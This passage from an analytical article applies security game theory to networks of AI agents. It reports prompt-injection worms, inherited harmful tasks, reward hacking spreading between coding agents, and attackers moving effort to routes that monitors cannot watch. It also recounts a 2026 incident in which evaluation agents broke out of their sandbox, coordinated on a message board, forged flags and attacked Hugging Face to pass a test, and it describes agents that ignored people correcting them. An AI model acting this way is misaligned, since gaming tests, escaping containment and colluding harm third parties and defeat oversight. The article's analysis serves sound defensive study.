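| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that refuses a harmful request may therefore still finish a harmful task that seems to be under way. The difference between the last two columns was statistically clear for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, but not for the other two models. Each model attempted each scenario only once under each condition.

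The high rates also depend on how complete the inherited work was. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories to roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of their length, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 5%, 20% and 5% of cases, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm, but it never completed the task safely; it ran out of time or left the task unresolved. In all six harmful cases with GLM-5.3 Flash, the shortened history still contained a complete action. An ordinary message that only suggests something unsafe may have much less influence.

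The experiment covers one handoff and doesn't test whether the second agent would pass the plan to a third, so using 40% to 95% as $q$ to conclude that two or three handoffs are enough for a cascade would be wrong. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) analyses a longer chain, in which each coding agent receives the previous agent's successful submissions. It derives a bound on the chance that agents keep cheating the tests after the first cheater has left, under stated assumptions about how later agents respond.

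### What the evaluations establish

Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, a single agent could have suffered the same failure, but only six of those 21 included a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack can succeed in a group of agents, but not whether the group made success more likely.

The test by Wu and colleagues has a similar problem. The model received the harmful history as if it were its own work, so the result may apply equally to one agent resuming its own task. The test doesn't show that another agent's involvement makes harm more likely.

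Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare because they measure different things, so a higher rate is only weak evidence of a greater danger. The 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the share of agents that followed an injected instruction. For AgentWorm's 63%, an infection had to persist, act and spread, but several attempts were allowed. The 95% for Qwen3.8-27B is the rate of harmful actions after the model inherited work.

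Of the 44 evaluations, 42 kept the same agents throughout. Real systems may add and remove agents while they run, which changes the routes an attack can take. Researchers have also studied recovery less than spread. Recovery may require more than removing the first infected agent, because anything it wrote to shared memory remains.

None of these rates measures how common compromise is outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues warn against that inference, and Zhang and colleagues released their worm only on a private network.

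### Which parameters researchers have measured

There is no reliable estimate of $p$, the chance that a failure starts at a player's own agent. Wu and colleagues observed harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks, but each model attempted only 20. Even zero failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The tasks also weren't a random sample of real work, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for deployed agents.

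The tests measure only part of the $q$ that the game models need. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, $q$ also includes the chance that the first failure happens at all, whereas the 63% for AgentWorm applies only once an infected agent has contacted its target. If an agent hears from five others and 1% of agents are infected, its chance of catching the worm is about 3%. If only one in 10,000 is infected, the chance is about 0.03%. Both estimates use the same 63%, and nobody has measured the share of agents that are infected.

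The cure rate depends on how often infected agents recover on their own and how quickly their owners find and clean them. In 90 trials with Zhang and colleagues' worm, no agent had removed the infection after five restarts, so recovery without outside help seems rare for this attack. How quickly owners act is unknown, and the projections depend heavily on it.

Researchers have measured some effects of network shape, but they have not mapped a deployed network of AI agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compares how private information leaks through different arrangements of agents. The rate at which information leaked to agents added by the arrangement ranged from 0% to 52.2%, though the 0% came from an arrangement where such a leak was impossible. The rate of unauthorised onward sharing ranged only from 84.3% to 86.0%. The arrangement therefore affected who received the information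 much more than whether agents passed it on.

Links between agents may not be obvious. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running public agent evaluations and found that supposedly separate runs sometimes shared a network, a workspace or an account. In one of the 14, they transferred data between two separate environments. They supplied the address themselves and used no AI agents, so the test shows that a link was available but not that an agent would find or use it.

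Evidence on the owners' choices is limited. Of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read, 51 required users to log in, only three restricted commands, and none turned on isolation. Many of these files were templates or backups, and owners who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. The time protection takes may explain part of the pattern. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and switched to a weaker setting. As with the firms hit by NotPetya, this evidence doesn't show whether owners protect too little.

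## Security games for networks of AI agents

The simplest security game for AI agents is Kunreuther and Heal's computer-network game with a measured transmission rate. Suppose that $n$ firms link their AI agents. Without protection, each firm has a 10% chance that an outsider compromises its agent, and a compromise costs the firm 1,000. The compromise then passes to each other firm with probability 0.63, the average success rate of AgentWorm, so the chance that an unprotected firm is compromised by an outsider and infects a given other firm is $q = 0.1 \times 0.63 = 0.063$. Protection stops outsiders but not compromises that arrive from other firms' agents. It is worth 100 to a firm without links, and $100 \times 0.937^{\,n-1}$ to a linked firm if none of the others buy it.

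| Number of firms | Value of protection to a lone buyer | Cost to each if nobody buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 157 |
| 10 | 56 | 499 |
| 50 | 4 | 963 |

At a price of 50, ten firms would all buy protection, but fifty firms might all go without it and bear a cost of 963 each.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable estimate of $p$ and the result depends heavily on it. If $p$ were 1%, a lone buyer among 50 firms would keep 73% of the value of protection instead of 4%.

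The kind of protection matters even more. Confining an agent's tools to a temporary environment stopped AgentWorm from getting in as well as getting out. In a group of ten firms, protection like that would be worth 499 to a firm if none of the other nine had it, and 100 if they all did. Firms would so have a reason to free-ride, but no reason to wait for others to buy it first.

Of three models from 2026, only the one about financial firms is an interdependent security game as Laszka and colleagues define it, in which several defenders each choose their own protection. The Agentic Network Security Game has a single defender, and the players in the game based on the Hugging Face incident choose whether to attack.

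### Underinvestment by financial firms

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies firms whose AI agents can pass compromises to each other. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views.

Each firm chooses $x_i$, the share of compromises that it prevents from starting in its own systems, at a cost of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}x_i^2$. A compromise that does start can travel along any chain of links, and each link multiplies its expected effect by $t$. Let $m_i$ be the expected number of times that a compromise starting at firm $i$ hits firm $i$ itself, including returns, and let $z_i$ be the expected number of times that it hits any firm. If compromises start at an unprotected firm at rate $p$ and each hit costs $L$, the firm's own best choice and the best joint choice are

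$$x_i^{\text{own}} = \frac{pL}{\kappa}\,m_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{joint}} = \frac{pL}{\kappa}\,z_i .$$

Suppose two firms are linked in both directions, with $t = 0.5$ and $pL/\kappa = 0.3$. A compromise that starts at one firm hits that firm 1.33 times on average and the other 0.67 times. Each firm therefore prevents 40% of compromises, although 60% would be best for the two together. The shortfall is proportional to $z_i - m_i$, the harm that a firm's compromises do to others, so it is largest for the firms that can reach the most others.

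Nagaraj and Lee also simulated 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each. With the illustrative parameters they chose, firms prevented about 13% of compromises on average, when about 43% would have been best. Requiring the best level cut expected harm by 39%, but the total cost of harm and prevention fell by only about 14%.

In this game each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that coordination can't help, because there is no better equilibrium to tip into. This conclusion follows from their assumption that losses add up. A firm hit twice loses twice, so a neighbour's failure never makes the firm's own protection less useful. In Kunreuther and Heal's game a neighbour's failure does make protection less useful, which makes tipping possible. Adding up losses seems right for an agent that leaks new data each time, but wrong for one that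 deletes a database.

They also say that only a mandate or cutting the links would close the gap. In their own model, a tax equal to the harm each firm passes on would also close it.

### Attackers who change route or target a shared model

Defenders can monitor some routes into an AI agent better than others. In Nagaraj and Lee's deflection theorem, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the defender can monitor and one it can't. More monitoring lowers the attacker's return on the monitored route, so the attacker moves effort to the other. In their example, the share of effort on the unmonitored route rises from 14% without monitoring to 99.8% with heavy monitoring, and the harm done through that route rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

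The paper's claim that detection "feeds the tail" depends on the assumption that the unmonitored route carries the irreversible harm. But in the paper's example, monitoring cuts harm through the monitored route from 0.93 to almost nothing, and total harm drops from 1.08 to 0.40. Monitoring backfires there only if a unit of irreversible harm counts for more than about 3.7 units of the other kind. The theorem also keeps the attacker's total effort fixed, although an attacker who earns less might try less hard.

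In this kind of displacement, the attacker switches to a different route into the same firms. One firm's monitoring doesn't push the attacker towards another firm, whereas a visible burglar alarm can push a burglar towards another house.

Another of their theorems concerns agents that all run on the same AI model. The damage from an attack on that model grows with the number of agents that depend on it, while the attacker's cost stays the same. In their example, an attacker who wants profit and fears retaliation prefers attacking the shared model to attacking a single firm once 36 agents depend on the model. For an attacker who mainly wants to do damage, five agents are enough.

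Running the same AI model makes two firms' security interdependent if attackers favour popular models, because each firm that adopts a model makes it a more attractive target and so raises the risk to its other users. If attacks are random, sharing a model doesn't have this effect.

### A game in which compromise changes an agent's goal

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces the Agentic Network Security Game, adapted from the CyGym simulator. In CyGym, an attacker compromises a computer by gaining access to it. In the new game, the attacker instead compromises an AI agent by giving it a new goal. The agent may still complete its legitimate task, so its owner may not notice anything wrong.

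The game has one attacker and one defender, and neither sees everything. The attacker picks an agent, a goal and one of two methods: planting instructions, which adds the attacker's goal to the agent's normal work, or hijacking a tool call, which replaces that work. Hijacking does more damage but is easier to detect. A malicious agent can also infect other agents by putting instructions in the outputs they receive.

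The defender has four options:

- Audit an agent, which gives an unreliable signal that gets clearer as the attacker's goal gets more valuable.
- Send the agent new instructions, which is the mildest response.
- Reset the agent, which removes the malicious goal but also erases its working history.
- Isolate the agent by cutting its links, which stops the compromise from spreading.

The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to learn which are still malicious. It gains the value of the goals those malicious agents achieve, while the defender loses the value of the work they corrupt, and the two amounts may differ.

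No formula gives the payoffs, so researchers have to simulate every pair of strategies. Lanier and colleagues tested a method that simulates only the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest. With seven strategies on each side, they already had results for 36 of the 49 pairs. Their method reached its best equilibrium after simulating one more pair, while a version that chose pairs at random needed four. (They had to use a simple predictor, because a neural network predicted the missing payoffs less accurately than a plain average would have.)

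These results show how to find an equilibrium with little computation, but not how often to audit or when to reset. The equilibrium also covers only the strategies in the test, so an attacker who uses a strategy outside the test might still exploit it.

A game with a single defender can't show whether separate owners would protect their agents too little. If each agent had its own owner, the incentive to protect it could be weak. An owner whose hijacked agent still does its job may lose very little, while the agents that receive its outputs become infected. If the owner reset the agent, the owner would lose the agent's working history, and the benefit would go mostly to others.

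### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, although no outsider had changed their goals. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) describes the incident using OpenAI's reports and a review of the agents' transcripts by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to attack a given program and capture a code called a flag. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. Some agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They used it to reach the internet and turned the server into a message board, which about 1,200 agents found. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

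However, under the test's published rules, a judge would check whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw, so a forged flag might not count. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for the scoring program or information about it. OpenAI's version of the test never made this check, so the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

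These agents chose to join the attack so they could pass the test OpenAI had set them. They were not infected, and better resistance to prompt injection would probably not have stopped them. But the line between choosing and being infected is not entirely clear here, because 25 of the 100 were acting on assignments from other agents.

Graber models AI agents' choice of when to attack, if ever, as a mean-field game, which has so many players that each responds to the crowd as a whole instead of to particular others. The players are the agents that have read the message board. Each gets a payoff of 1 for passing the test.

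Let $\pi$ be the probability that an agent assigns to the scorer checking how it got the flag. An agent that stays out of the attack passes only if there is no check. An agent that attacks can alter its own record at rate $\psi$, which gains it a pass if there is a check. It also expects to be caught at rate $\eta$, which costs it a pass if there is no check. Attacking is therefore worthwhile when $\pi\psi > (1-\pi)\eta$, or

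$$\pi > \frac{\eta}{\psi+\eta}.$$

With $\psi = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the threshold is a third. It is lower if agents also value helping the others on the board. Graber proves that no agent attacks unless $\pi$ is above

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta+\psi+\varepsilon a M},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the weight that agents put on others' benefit, $a$ is the rate at which attackers find a method that works for everyone, and $M$ is the largest share of the agents on the board at once. In the records $M$ was 0.474. With $a = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.99$, the threshold falls to about a quarter.

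An evaluator could prevent the attack by announcing that there will be no check, but then the test couldn't detect cheating. A more credible check gives agents more reason to tamper with the evidence. Decoy credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them would increase $\eta$, and raising $\eta$ from 0.5 to 1 would raise the threshold from one third to one half.

Graber's preferred remedy is to keep the records where agents can't alter them. Then $\psi$ and $a$ are both zero, and as long as attacking carries some risk, no agent attacks unless it is certain there will be a check. He admits that this is close to true by definition, because agents in the model have no other reason to attack.

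In the basic version of the model, attacks are strategic substitutes. If one attacker finds a general way to fool the scorer, every agent benefits, so each has a reason to let others take the risk. The records look more like tipping, because the share of agents on the board that were attacking was about 22% for 32 hours and then rose to 92% over the next 13 hours or so.

But Graber produced a similar curve from a version in which the agents' choices don't affect each other. The agents differ only in how likely they think a check is, and each new hacking method posted on the board makes attacking worthwhile for more of them. This version matched five of the six features of the records that he compared. The match is only limited support for this version, which has five adjustable parameters and takes the timing of the discoveries from the records. But it does show that a sudden rush to join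 can happen without tipping.

The model also leaves out the dozen or so agents that made the discoveries. These agents were not interchangeable, since some assigned work to others.

### Who the player is

The older games assume that one party owns a node, chooses its protection and bears its losses. With AI agents, a developer trains the model to resist injected instructions, the firm that deploys the agent sets its permissions, and the agent chooses actions as it runs.

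A developer can protect all its customers at once. If it bore all their losses, it would account for the harm they do to each other, as a single insurer would. With 50 firms in the illustration, it would pay 50 per firm to avoid losses of 963. But it bears those losses only if customers will pay more for a safer AI model or a court makes it liable. In Lelarge's model, a monopolist gains nothing by offering better protection.

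In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, and another company suffered the attack. OpenAI's choice of safeguards therefore had an externality, whatever we assume about the agents.

Treating the AI agent as the player means making an assumption about its goals. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, point out that terms such as "planning" and "colluding" describe an agent's behaviour and don't imply human-like intent. A game requires only consistent behaviour, but an agent whose goal an attacker can rewrite doesn't have consistent payoffs. Graber's result about unalterable records holds for agents with any beliefs short of certainty, but still assumes they weigh a pass against the risk of getting caught.

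### Failures that happen together

The illustration also assumes that outside attacks hit firms independently. Suppose instead that all the agents run on the same model, and an attack that compromises every unprotected agent at once has a 10% chance of occurring. Each firm's direct risk is still 10%. But if $k$ other firms are unprotected, protection is worth only $100 \times 0.37^{k}$, because when the attack comes, all $k$ of them can pass it on to the protected firm.

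If only one of ten firms buys protection, it therefore gains almost nothing. At a price of 50, a firm in the original version would still buy protection if ten others were unprotected, but in this version one unprotected firm is enough to deter all the others from buying. This makes the game much like a weakest-link game. In the worst outcome, however, where none of the ten firms buys protection, each has an expected loss of 100 instead of 499, because the failures overlap.

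Shared models also weaken monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors built on the same model does little to correct the errors they share. Averaging the readings of ten monitors lowers the variance to 10% of a single monitor's if their errors are independent, but only to 55% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### Protection that makes agents less useful

In the older games, protection costs its buyer money and affects other players only by changing their risk. Firms often protect an AI agent by limiting what it can do, which can also make it less useful to the firms' partners.

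If each link between two agents in the illustration is worth 40 to each of the two firms, one of the ten unprotected firms can gain by disconnecting its agent. It gives up 360 and avoids an expected loss of 399, so it gains 39. The other nine firms also lose 360 in total from the missing links but avoid only 303 in expected losses, so together they are 57 worse off. Protection has a negative externality here even though no attacker moves on to a new target, and the firm disconnects even though this leaves the ten firms worse off overall.

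### Links that nobody planned

Most security games start from a fixed network. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were supposed to be separate, and the link between them didn't exist until they built the message board. OpenAI couldn't have included that link in a map of the network when it chose its safeguards.

The agents also moved faster than people could respond. Of the 163 agents that first read the board after the fifth of the six main discoveries, 87% attacked, typically within 20 minutes of arriving. According to Graber, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, a week after activity on the board had died down. A model in which players gradually adjust to each other's protection fits such an event poorly, because defenders have to choose nearly all their protection in advance.

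Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring can't lower the chance of an instantaneous, irreversible action, because the monitor can detect it only after it has happened. A compulsory delay, such as a settlement period for payments, would give the monitor time to act.

Dividing a network into separate parts can also help, but less against an attacker who can enter in many places. In one example, an attack on an undivided network reaches 80% of the agents. With four separate parts, an attacker with one entry point reaches 20%, but one who enters all four parts reaches 80% again. Division therefore helps much less if one stolen password opens every part.

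### Who can apply which control

Reid and colleagues sort systems of AI agents by how much governance the agents share, because that determines who can act. The examples in the table come from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of Reid and colleagues' report by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

| Setting | Who can act | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
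| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation, on the whole system | Fixed message formats, a mix of models, a return to an earlier saved state |
| Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | The members together | Shared monitoring data, a common identity system, automatic halts |
| Agents meet strangers on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agent, and whoever runs the public infrastructure | Narrow permissions, identity registers, reputation systems |

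An organisation that runs every agent bears the harm the agents do to each other, so that harm gives it no reason to underinvest in security. It can also use different models for different agents as an ordinary design decision. When several firms run the agents, nobody can make that decision for all of them, although each firm that picks the most popular model adds to the shared risk.

Organisations that agree on rules can require each other to apply controls, much as the airlines do through contracts and audits in the airline game. In such games, however, a member may gain by joining the agreement and then not applying the controls. Reid and colleagues leave out cases where people break the agreed rules, so their framework shows who could apply a control but not whether they would want to.

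On the open internet, an organisation can restrict its agent or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that a restricted agent is easier to control but less useful for general work, and that the infrastructure for checking whether agents meet the standards is not widely established. One agent can also pose as many, so a firm may not know how many players it faces. A possible remedy is to allow each person only one root identity and tie all their agents to it.

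### How well these games fit

The best reason to apply these games to AI agents is that the externality is the same as it was for airlines. One party's weak security puts others at risk, whether the threat travels in a suitcase or in a message. AI agents may even suit the models better than airlines did, because researchers can attack the same agent thousands of times and measure how often a compromise spreads. They could not run such tests with bombs on airlines.

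Treating the answer from one version of the game as general is risky. In the illustration, when only one of ten firms buys protection, that protection is worth 56 to the firm if it stops only attacks from outside, 499 if it also stops compromises from other agents, and almost nothing if it stops only outside attacks and these hit every firm at once. A regulator might try to tip the firms into buying protection in one case and would have to deal with free-riding in another.

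None of the three models has been tested against what firms spend on protecting AI agents. But Graber compared his model with the records of an incident, and the version without any interaction between the agents reproduced most of the rise in attacks.

Some failures involve no attack. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which one agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed, and all switched to trying to recover it, even though people kept telling them it had never existed. We could describe this with a $p$ and a $q$, but better protection against outsiders would not have prevented it.
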